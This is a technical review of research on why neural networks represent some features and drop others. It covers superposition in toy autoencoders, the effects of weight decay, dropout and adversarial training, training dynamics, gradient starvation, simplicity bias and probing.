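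*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports how weight decay affects the number of features that toy autoencoders represent, counting a feature as represented if its vector is longer than 1/2. The networks represented nearly all n features when weight decay was weak, but only about m, roughly one per dimension, when it was strong. The number fell smoothly as weight decay increased, for a range of feature frequency distributions.

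Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay also favours helpful overlap when data are correlated, because overlap needs smaller weights. Representing each feature at full length and filtering out the interference needs a squared norm about equal to the number of represented features, while projecting the data onto m shared directions needs a squared norm of only m. Their experiments support this. The clusters of related words faded as the width rose from 200 to 800, and returned at 800 when they added weight decay. They judged the clusters mainly from two-dimensional maps of the word directions, which show the change in geometry but not how many words the layer gained or lost.

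Strong weight decay pushes a network towards a solution with a squared norm near m. If the features are independent, the network keeps about m of them and drops the rest. If they are correlated, it can partly represent many more features with the same norm, because each of the m directions can carry what a whole group of features has in common.

### Dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction of a layer's neurons to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured its effect on the number of features. Since their networks' features were unknown, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and computed pᵢ, the share of the total activation that each learned direction received. (This pᵢ is a share, not a firing probability.) The effective number of features is

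F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 4 when four directions have equal shares, and about 2.6 when one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. In 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and five dimensions, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights.

F counts features only indirectly, because it gives less weight to those that are rarely or weakly active. It can fall because the network has dropped features or because activity has become concentrated in fewer features. It also depends on the size and settings of the sparse autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

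The dropout experiment used small networks trained on three parity tasks at once. Each task was to report whether the number of ones among four particular input bits was odd or even. The hidden layers had 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9. As the rate rose, F fell steadily, by up to half. The narrow networks lost features sharply, and the wide ones were less sensitive to dropout.

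Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout forces the network to store each feature redundantly, which leaves room for fewer features. Spreading a feature over more neurons does not by itself make it redundant. In the 45-degree rotation described earlier, each feature is spread over two neurons, but losing one neuron leaves only the sum or the difference of the two features. A feature survives the loss of either neuron only if it can be read from each one alone, so the two neurons then hold one feature instead of two. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) describes the same trade-off in terms of information. If dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers, a code without redundancy retains about (1 − D)ᴺ of the original capacity, while a suitable redundant code retains about 1 − D. With half the neurons removed in each of three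 layers, the code without redundancy retains about an eighth of the capacity and the redundant code about half.

This explanation fits the greater sensitivity of narrow networks, but the experiment does not establish it. Accuracy fell along with F, so the networks may have learned the tasks less well. A stronger test would be to train a network with dropout on synthetic data with known features, and check whether each surviving feature can be decoded from different subsets of neurons. If redundancy is the cause, the least important features should disappear first, and widening the layer should bring them back at the same dropout rate.

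### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds small changes to the inputs, chosen to cause as much error as possible. When feature directions overlap, slight changes to many other features can add up to a large shift in one feature's readout. If n unit-length directions are spread evenly through m dimensions, an input change of fixed size can shift a readout, before the ReLU, by up to √(n/m) times as much as if the feature had its own dimension, so the squared error grows in proportion to n/m.

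Elhage and colleagues found that when superposition formed in toy autoencoders, they became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and that this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They predicted that adversarial training would make networks represent fewer features. It did in a brief trial, but eliminating superposition required adversarial changes to the input as large as 80% of its length.

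Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers, from networks with one hidden layer to ResNet-18, a standard deep network. They varied the strength of adversarial training, the number of classes and network width, and measured F in each layer. Adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value when the task was to separate two classes, but with ten classes F fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers. Among single-layer networks, those with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

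The paper describes two regimes, in which networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist the changes and networks without it have to prune features. Both occurred in ResNet-18, where F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Some results don't fit this account. Moderate adversarial training sometimes raised F where stronger training lowered it below the starting point, and two-class networks occasionally had fewer features than three-class ones. The experiments also don't show whether the added features are new or variants of old ones.

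The table lists the effect of each factor on the features a layer keeps.

| Factor | Direction of effect | Setting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features rarely active together | More kept, in opposed directions | Toy autoencoders (Elhage and colleagues) | Strong in toy models, where calculation and training agree |
| Features often active together | Separated if there is room, otherwise merged | Toy autoencoders with up to 20 features | Strong for small networks |
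| Correlations shared by many features | More recovered in part, with help from related features | 10,000 words of real text (Prieto and colleagues) | Good, with known features and two text collections, but mostly one architecture |
| Importance on some inputs only | None, if the network cannot infer the context | 20 features in ten dimensions | Informal runs, but the result follows from the loss |
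| Unequal sparsity | Fewer kept | Five features in two dimensions, 80 in 20 | Informal and weak alone; Guo and colleagues also found that full representation needs more width |
| Weight decay | Fewer independent features kept; more overlap among related ones | Toy autoencoders, synthetic data and text | Moderate |
| Dropout | Lower estimate, by up to half | Three parity tasks, widths 16 to 128 | Weak, with an indirect count and an untested explanation |
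| Adversarial training | Lower estimate for hard tasks or narrow networks, higher for easy tasks or wide ones | Image classifiers (Bereska and colleagues) | Moderate for the overall pattern, weak for its cause |

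## Does training reach the best selection?

Most of the calculations so far compare the losses of finished networks, without considering how training reaches them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It can therefore get stuck at weights that no small change would improve, even though very different weights would have a lower loss. Training can also stop before the network has learned to represent a feature, or use too few examples to reveal the feature. In any of these cases, the network may leave out a feature that the lowest-loss network would represent.

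### Plateaus and sudden drops

As a toy autoencoder trains, its loss often stays almost constant for a long time, falls sharply and then levels off again. Chen, Lau and colleagues studied these steps in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), using networks with six equally important features and two dimensions. Each input has exactly one active feature, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The plateaus occur near critical points, which are sets of weights where the loss has no slope in any direction. Many of these points are regular polygons with a feature direction at each corner. A square represents four of the six features, a pentagon five, and a hexagon all six.

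| Arrangement | Output for the dropped feature | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with adjusted bias | its average, 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | none dropped | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a critical point. For these three arrangements, it is half the number of parameters that the loss fixes. The network has 18 parameters (12 weights and six biases). Rotating all the directions together doesn't change the output, so the loss fixes 17 parameters in the hexagon. In the plain pentagon, the dropped feature's two weights and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the output, so the loss fixes 14.

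Chen, Lau and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting some from a slightly disturbed square and 400 others from a wider range of weights. The networks moved from one plateau to the next, and at each step the loss fell and the estimated coefficient rose. A common route was from a square to a pentagon and then to a pentagon with an adjusted bias. None of the observed runs went from a pentagon to the hexagon, although even the better pentagon has a loss 28% higher than the hexagon's.

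The same paper also looked at Bayesian learning, which gives every possible set of weights a probability based on how well it fits the examples, rather than following a path from one set to another. The hexagon became more probable than the pentagon at between 600 and 700 examples, close to the theoretical prediction of 600. The 1,000 examples used in training were therefore enough to favour the hexagon, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why gradient descent did not reach it. The paper allows that gradient descent may be able to move from the pentagon to the hexagon, but is very unlikely to do so at any given moment of training.

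### Features stuck at zero

The pentagon's unused parameters may explain why the sixth feature remains unrepresented. If a feature has a short direction and a large negative bias, the ReLU sets its output to zero on every input. A slightly different weight or bias would still give zero, so the error on this feature produces no gradient. The feature's direction can still affect other outputs, but only by interfering with them, so training does not tend to lengthen it.

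In an informal project that they describe as unfinished, Neubauer and Assis found many features stuck in this way. Their networks also had six features and two dimensions, but the features were 0 or 1 and at least one was active on every input. At each of ten levels of sparsity, they trained 200 networks from each of two starting points. One was a hexagon with directions of length √2 and biases of −1, and the other was a randomly disturbed square.

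This hexagon makes no error when a single feature is active, because its negative biases cancel the leakage between neighbours, as in the pentagon of 0/1 features described earlier. Neubauer and Assis point out that it differs from the hexagon in the earlier study, but the data differ too. With values spread between 0 and 1, this hexagon would have a loss of about 0.083, well above the 0.048 in the table.

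For the sparsest data, the hexagon had the lowest loss, but networks that started from a square seldom reached it. Many ended with at least one dead feature, and Neubauer and Assis consider this the main reason these networks had a higher average loss. In a few extra runs with a step size ten times larger, more networks found the hexagon, so the arrangement a network reaches depends on the training settings as well as on the loss.

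Starting from the hexagon worked better. On denser data, where representing all six features is no longer best, the networks could drop features, and they generally ended close to the lowest loss found. On the densest data, however, some hexagons turned into squares with a loss of about 0.25, while the best networks reached about 0.15. Still, training seems to remove a feature that starts with a long direction more easily than it revives one that starts dead. That may partly explain why Guo and colleagues, who started every direction at length 1, got nearly identical results from ten random seeds.

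Initialization can also determine which of several equal features the network keeps. Each of the six possible pentagons leaves out a different feature, and all six have the same loss because the features are equally important and equally frequent. In the runs that Neubauer and Assis examined, the dead features were generally those that had started with a small weight and a large negative bias. Two networks trained on the same data may therefore drop different features without either being worse.

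These traps may matter less in wider layers, where a direction has more ways to move. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) sometimes had to train several two-dimensional networks and keep the one with the lowest training loss. They found that the random seed mattered much less with more than three dimensions.

### Sharing a neuron by chance

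Initialization can make features share a neuron even when the layer has room for all of them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) calls this incidental polysemanticity and studies it in a toy autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n), trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For a direction of fixed length, this penalty is smallest when the direction lies along a single neuron. Training therefore strengthens a feature's largest weights and shrinks the others until only one remains, usually the one that was largest at the start.

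Two features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so on average n(n − 1)/(2m) pairs collide. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one of them has to move. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and the two can stay. About half of the collisions are of the second kind, which gives roughly

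n²/(4m)

polysemantic neurons at the end of training. For 256 features, this is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed with the formula. To make such neurons rare, the width would have to grow with the square of the number of features.

In these experiments only one feature is active at a time, so an opposed pair causes no error. Independent features would sometimes be active together, and a layer with spare neurons would then have a lower loss if it separated them. The penalty can still prevent this separation. Training must first give one of the features a small weight ε on an unused neuron, which raises the penalty in proportion to ε but reduces the interference only in proportion to ε². The first steps therefore increase the total loss, even though full separation would lower it. Random variation between training steps might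 get the network past this increase, particularly if the penalty is weak or the features are often active together. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity.

The training path can change how many features each neuron responds to, with little effect on how well the network performs. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 features, of which eight were active on an average input, into 64 numbers. They then trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each step) reached almost the same loss but differed greatly in how many neurons responded to a single feature. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one such neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that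 came close to responding to them alone. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to more than one feature.

Starting the biases near −1, with a little weight decay on them during the first half of training, produced mostly single-feature neurons at every learning rate. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that the different solutions are separate minima, because they would expect the neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off if a path of equal loss connected the solutions. The losses were not always equal, however, and networks with more single-feature neurons performed better when the task was to recover the features' absolute values.

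When some features were much rarer than others, the number of single-feature neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues explain that the network was still learning rare features, which takes a long time and barely changes the loss. If training had stopped when the loss seemed to settle, the network would have missed some features it was able to learn.

### The order in which features enter

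Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, offer a theory of which feature a network learns next. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights start very small. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Each dormant neuron has a utility,

U = average over inputs of (the neuron's output × the network's current error),

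where the error is the target minus the output, and the neuron's weights are scaled to unit length. A neuron has high utility if its output would help cancel the error.

Training quickly turns each dormant neuron towards a direction of high utility, while its weights grow much more slowly. In the simplest case, a neuron with constant utility U grows exponentially and needs a time of

ln(1/ε) / (2ηU)

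to grow from length ε to length 1, where η is the learning rate. Suppose that two neurons start at length 0.001 and one has twice the utility of the other. When the first reaches length 1, the second has grown to only about 0.03. The loss barely moves while both neurons are small, and drops once the first becomes active.

All the active neurons then adjust together to reduce the loss, which removes what they have learned from the remaining error. Any other dormant neuron that was turning towards the same feature no longer gains utility from it and turns towards another. The cycle repeats until no dormant neurons are left or the network reaches a local minimum. The selection is greedy because each step adds whatever helps most with the current error, without comparing complete sets of features.

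Kunin and colleagues proved that their theory matches gradient descent with very small steps for one simple type of linear network, as the initial weights approach zero. This hasn't been proved for other networks, but the order and timing of learning in experiments match the theory's predictions. For example, networks trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number learn features that are waves of different frequencies, from strongest to weakest in the data.

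With many features, these sudden steps can add up to a smooth loss curve. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, trained networks to learn a sum of many components, each of which depends on the input along its own direction. The strength of component i is proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1/2. The network learns each component suddenly, after a time that depends on the component's strength and on how closely the nearest neuron pointed towards it at the start. In the simplest case they cover,

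Tᵢ ∝ 1/(aᵢvᵢ²),

where aᵢ is the component's strength and vᵢ is that initial overlap. A component half as strong as another enters at the same time if its initial overlap is about 1.4 times as large. Luck at initialization can therefore reorder components of similar strength, but large differences in strength still dominate.

The network learns the i-th strongest component after a time proportional to i^β. For β = 1, the hundredth component takes about 100 times as long as the first, and the loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the training time. A network with m neurons learns about the m strongest components, up to logarithmic factors, and leaves an error proportional to m^(1−2β). In this setting, training comes close to the best selection that gives each component its own neuron. But the inputs are dense random numbers, so the result doesn't show whether training finds solutions in which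 rare features share dimensions.

A bottleneck may change this order. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, gave 1,024 features firing probabilities proportional to i^(−a) and importance that fell as a power of i with exponent b. In a linear network with 1,024 dimensions, the speed at which the network learns a feature is proportional to the feature's frequency, so a feature that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long. Partway through training, the network had learned the 400 or so most frequent features and had barely started on the rest. The loss in this phase fell as

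t^(−(a + 2b − 1)/a).

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent has a magnitude of only about 0.09. When the features instead had to pass through 128, 256 or 512 dimensions, the errors on all of them fell together, and the loss fell approximately as 1/t for every frequency distribution and importance tested. The narrower network had the lower loss in the middle of training, but later reached a plateau that the wide network did not reach.

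This result provides little evidence about which features a network would learn to represent. The matrix that compresses the features is random, with every direction fixed at length 1, so training cannot drop a feature by shortening its direction. The narrow networks also had a ReLU and a bias, which the wide ones lacked, so the bottleneck was not the only difference between them. The 1/t decline appeared only with the ReLU and bias, and the paper does not explain the exponent. A useful next test would be to train the compression matrix as well and check whether the rare features still improve along with the frequent ones.

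### Too few examples

Longer training doesn't help if the examples contain too little information about a feature. Henighan and colleagues trained toy autoencoders on training sets of limited size, with every input rescaled to length 1. Most of their runs used 10,000 features, two dimensions and p = 0.001, so about ten features were active on each input.

On small training sets, the networks represented individual examples. The feature directions looked disordered, but the activations for T training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. Two examples have on average only 0.01 active features in common, so most pairs are at right angles, and the network never receives two examples at once. Examples can therefore share dimensions, as described earlier for features that are never active together. There are also far fewer examples than features. With unlimited numerical precision,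 the network could memorize any number of examples this way, even in two dimensions, if the examples were at right angles to each other.

On large training sets, the networks represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these regimes, the arrangements were messy, and the loss on new examples rose to a peak before falling again, a pattern called double descent. Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment in a comment published with the paper and found the same three regimes, but at different training set sizes.

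| Two-dimensional networks | Original | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Regular polygons of examples break down | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences. Every input has length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of exactly 1. At the peak, both sets of networks had a loss above 1 on new examples, so they did worse than if they had stored nothing.

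The peak also appears at widths other than two dimensions. When Henighan and colleagues varied both the width and the number of examples, they found regions where either widening the layer or adding data increased the test loss. In another comment, Marius Hobbhahn reports the same pattern with a tenth as many features, each active more often, and with other loss functions.

Jermyn also tested what determines how many training examples a network needs before it represents features. Weight decay had no effect, but the firing probability p did. Networks with very different values of p all began to represent features once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training set, probably because a network can learn to distinguish features only after they have appeared in several different combinations. At p = 0.001, ten occurrences take about 10,000 examples, which lies between the two results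 in the table. The threshold of ten was less exact in layers with more than two dimensions.

If a similar threshold holds more widely, a feature with firing probability p would need about 10/p training examples. A feature that occurs once in a million examples would need about 10 million, however wide the layer is. With fewer, the network might memorize the examples that contain the feature or leave the feature out, even if representing it would reduce the loss on new data. But every feature in these experiments was equally rare, and the networks were trained on the whole training set 50,000 times. The experiments don't show whether the same threshold applies to a rare feature among common ones, or to a network trained on each example only once.

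Repeated examples can also displace features. In a further test, Jermyn repeated one of 30,000 examples. Two or three copies had no visible effect, but with five copies the network represented that example and four features instead of five. A simple count fits this threshold if there were again 10,000 features. The squared lengths of the inputs add up to 30,000, or three per feature, while five copies of one example contribute five. Memorizing the repeated example then reduces training error more than representing a fifth feature does, even though only the feature would help with new inputs.

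## Why would a network with spare width ignore useful features?

The toy autoencoder's loss adds up the errors on all n features, so losing any feature raises it. A classifier's loss depends only on how well the network predicts the label, and a language model's loss depends only on how well it predicts the next word. These networks can leave out any feature that would not have improved their predictions, even when they have spare dimensions. On this account, the layer in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* that keeps 10 of 10 million features has room for more, but keeping the others would not lower its loss.

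A network with spare width may still fail to represent a feature for three reasons. The feature may be irrelevant to the task, as ink colour is to reading a digit. It may be redundant, because another feature already supplies the same information about the output. Or it may be useful, but so much harder to learn than other features that the network never learns it during training.

The toy autoencoder can model an irrelevant feature by setting its importance to zero, but it can't model redundancy, because its importances are fixed. In a classifier, the value of a feature depends on what else the network represents. Suppose a network has to predict a yes-or-no label, and two features each match the label 90% of the time, with independent errors. Using one of them lowers the best possible average loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) from 0.693 to 0.325, a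 drop of 0.368. Adding the other lowers the loss by only another 0.146. If the two features always agree, adding the second doesn't lower the loss at all.

Features are probably less often irrelevant or redundant for a language model than for a classifier with one label. As the forum post notes, many seemingly unimportant features of the training data help predict the next word.

### Gradient starvation

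Redundancy and difficulty can work together, because learning an easy feature can stop a network from later learning a harder one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gives a theory of this effect. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

The effect arises from the shape of the logistic loss, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. Let z be the network's output in favour of the correct label, so that z = 0 means even odds. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), the probability given to the correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the size of the gradient is

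g = 1/(1 + e^z).

Let z be the network's logit, signed so that positive values mean a correct answer. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to z has size 1/(1 + e^z), which is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.018 at z = 4 and 0.0009 at z = 7. Once the network classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example has almost no further effect on the weights, whichever feature made the answer correct.

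Now take two features that both match the label on every example. The strong one has the value +1 or −1, and the weak one +0.1 or −0.1. The smaller scale stands in for a feature that is harder to learn. The network multiplies each feature by a weight, starting from zero, and adds the results. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the strong feature's contribution to z grows at the rate g and the weak feature's at 0.01g, because the scale enters once in the gradient and again in the output. The weak feature therefore always supplies 1/101 of the total. Solving for z after training time t (the number of steps times their size) gives

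z + e^z − 1 = 1.01t.

If the network has only the weak feature to learn from, 0.01t replaces 1.01t.

| Training time | Strong feature's contribution to z | Weak feature's contribution | Weak feature's contribution when trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.17 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 4.53 | 0.045 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 6.84 | 0.068 | 2.18 |
| 10,000 | 9.13 | 0.091 | 4.57 |

At t = 1,000, the network gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% when both features are present. If only the weak feature is present, that probability is 51.7%, barely above chance. A network trained on the weak feature alone would give 89.8%. The weak feature is just as reliable as the strong one, but its weight has almost stopped growing because g has fallen to about 0.001.

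Squared error would also halt learning of the weak feature in this example, because the two features are copies of each other at different scales. But when features are perpendicular directions in the data, a network whose output is linear in its weights learns them independently with squared error, whereas with the logistic loss, progress along one direction reduces the gradient along the others. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, with the logistic loss and weight decay, if two directions are only slightly coupled, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof applies in the limit of infinite width, so a shortage of neurons can't be the cause.

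In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden neurons had to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a small shift opened a narrow gap between the crescents, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not bring back the curved boundary.

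Pezeshki and colleagues propose replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared output, which keeps z small enough that the gradient doesn't vanish. The penalty can help only if the features vary separately, so it would not help in the worked example, where both weights would still stop growing at the same time. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label on 80% or 90% of the training images but on only 10% of the test images. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty.

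Both networks had learned colour, since each scored 9.4% on blank images with the reversed colours. The penalty had added shape without removing colour. It also lowered accuracy on the training images from 91.1% to 70.0%. A network that followed colour alone would have scored about 85% there, so the penalised network must often have followed shape when the two disagreed. The 68.4% is also somewhat inflated, because the standard procedure for this task tunes the settings on the test images.

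### Shape, colour and texture

Nobody has a complete list of the features that predict the labels of ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies therefore used partly synthetic data, in which features are easier to define. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 on subsets of these images, then trained linear probes on the upper layers to detect shape, texture and colour.

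The probes worked even on untrained networks. They recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, shape less accurately and texture least accurately, though all three were well above chance. Random weights scramble an image but leave much of its information readable, and some properties remain more readable than others.

When only one property determined the label, training made that property easier to decode and the two irrelevant ones harder, though probes still recovered them above chance. When two properties both predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture, the same order as before training. In some of AlexNet's layers, training made the less decodable property harder to decode than in the untrained network, although it predicted every label.

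A partly redundant property did little better. Hermann and Lampinen used images in which one property determined the label and another matched it 10% to 90% of the time. The correlated property generally stayed at or below its untrained level, and rose slightly above it only at 90%.

A further experiment tested whether a network would prefer an easier feature that was less reliable. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required an exclusive-or, which depends on how inputs combine. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied mainly on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. The network had just 256 training examples, which may have been too few to make the hard feature worth learning.

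### Simple features and idle neurons

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used larger training sets and a precise definition of simplicity. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions first, or to find only simple functions. In their synthetic data, a linear feature separates the two classes at a single threshold. A five-slab feature places the classes in five alternating bands, so using it takes four thresholds. Either feature alone predicts every label.

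Shah and colleagues tested which features trained networks used by shuffling the values of some features among the test examples, which broke their link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The slab features were learnable, since networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature used them to reach 100% accuracy.

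Lack of room is an unlikely explanation. One network had 2,000 hidden neurons for 250 features and still used only the linear feature. Four deep image classifiers, trained on pictures of a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a car or truck, likewise relied on the digit alone. Yet one of them classified 95.4% of the photographs correctly when trained on the photographs by themselves.

In these tests the ignored features were redundant, so ignoring them did not reduce accuracy on similar data. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature unreliable, so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, while every seven-slab feature still predicted all of them. Networks with 100 to 300 neurons per layer still relied on the linear feature alone and scored 94% to 95% on new data. On the training data they scored 98.4% to 99.9%, more than the linear feature allows, presumably because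 they had memorized most of the examples it got wrong. Those were the only examples that still produced much gradient, so memorizing them left little gradient for learning a slab feature.

### When every feature has its own output

The features in these experiments competed to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature a separate output. In their simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and was trained to output two features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but by the end of training it output both perfectly on new data.

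Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy feature still explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the hard one did. When they kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions.

Learning order explains part of the gap, since training the hard feature first narrowed it without closing it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in many ways, which spreads the variance over intermediate patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

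Rarity had a similar effect. Features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself. A yes-or-no feature has variance 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%, so the rarer one would explain 36% as much variance even if both moved the activations equally far.

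Simpler features did not always explain the most variance. When ResNets were trained to output the colour, texture and shape of a single object, shape explained the most variance, although the networks learned colour first. With three objects in the image and yes-or-no outputs, the order reversed. The general bias towards simple features is well supported in these small networks, but it doesn't reliably predict which features will explain the most variance in a particular network.

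### Larger models and newer tests

The most extreme result, in which a network uses one feature and ignores hundreds, comes from data designed to produce it. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It found that simple features appeared earlier and mattered more to the networks' decisions, but complex ones still contributed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that researchers had mostly measured simplicity bias in small models and had not validated the measures on large ones.

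Work from 2026 treats the bias less as a fixed property of networks and more as a result of the data and the training method. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning with compressing a dataset. The total cost of a solution is

L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A complex solution becomes cheaper than a simple one when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If the simple solution takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per example, and the complex one takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.1, the switch comes at 1,900/0.4 = 4,750 examples.

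Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with small watermarks. They report that trained networks moved from simple to complex features along the path the theory predicts. The formula also clarifies Shah and colleagues' results. If the simple feature predicts every label, a complex one saves nothing per example, and no amount of data makes it worthwhile. If the simple feature is right 95% of the time, the network should eventually learn the complex one given enough data, but it may need far more examples than it would to learn the complex feature by itself.

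But more data doesn't always help. The theory predicts that once the amount of data passes a second threshold, the network switches to even more complex features that hold only in the environments the data came from, such as the watermarks in these experiments.

Whether a network ignores a useful feature also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealized version of Muon, a newer optimizer, on networks without nonlinear steps. Gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while the idealized Muon learns them all at the same speed. That should protect weak features from starvation, but according to the paper, it may also make a network rely more on misleading features.

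The evidence for language models is less direct. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that a model can often predict text from a familiar phrase, so its loss falls before it has learned anything deeper about the passage. The paper proposes finding the examples that a small model learns slowly and training on them more often. But one can't tell from a low loss which features produced it, so confirming this argument requires planted features or probes.

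Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the stacked digits and photographs with a modified form of gradient descent, applied in rounds to make networks learn more varied features. Probes of the middle layers recovered the photograph's content much better from later rounds than from early ones, so the networks could represent it when trained to do so. On a harder image test, the method did no better than training networks separately, though a different method, which penalizes similarity between networks, did. No version that Yunis tried improved on separately trained networks in language modelling.

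Yunis also found signs of spare room in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a language model. He split each weight matrix into components and removed the smaller half from every layer but the last, and the networks performed almost as well. The removed components may still have held features, since a rare feature has little effect on average performance, and the hard features in Lampinen and colleagues' networks also accounted for little variance.

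### Unused but still decodable

A layer may still contain a feature that the output ignores. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test examines only the output, so it shows that the networks did not use the slab features but cannot show whether a hidden layer carried them. In Hermann and Lampinen's networks, training made irrelevant properties less decodable, but they could still be decoded to some extent. This suppression differs from what happens in the toy autoencoder, where a dropped feature's direction shrinks to almost nothing.

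A successful probe may therefore be weak evidence of what a network learned in training. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A probe's score on a trained network should be compared with a score from an untrained one, for the same reason that Garg compares probe scores with what simple inputs allow.

A layer can also carry the inputs needed to compute a feature without carrying the feature itself. When the hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's binary task went unused, linear probes could not recover it reliably, and nonlinear ones did little better. Yet probes could still read individual inputs with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept much of the input information without computing the feature. Combining such readings compounds their errors. If two readings are each right 80% of the time,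 with independent errors, their exclusive-or is right only 68% of the time.

Even a feature that the network has fully learned may go unused in a later task. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden layers of networks that could output both easy and hard features. When both features predicted the new label well, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A strongly represented feature is quicker to learn from, so the original imbalance in how strongly features are represented can carry over to the next task.

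### Doubling the width

If a layer lacks room, doubling its width should help. In the toy autoencoder, doubling the width would let a layer below the critical width represent roughly twice as many features, and would cut the interference loss of a layer above it by about half. The other causes lead to different predictions about the effect of doubling the width.

| Why the feature is missing | Effect of doubling the width | What should bring the feature in |
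|---|---|---|
| No room | Represented, if it is next in importance | More width |
| Irrelevant to the task | None | A task that needs it |
| Redundant | None | Examples on which the two features disagree |
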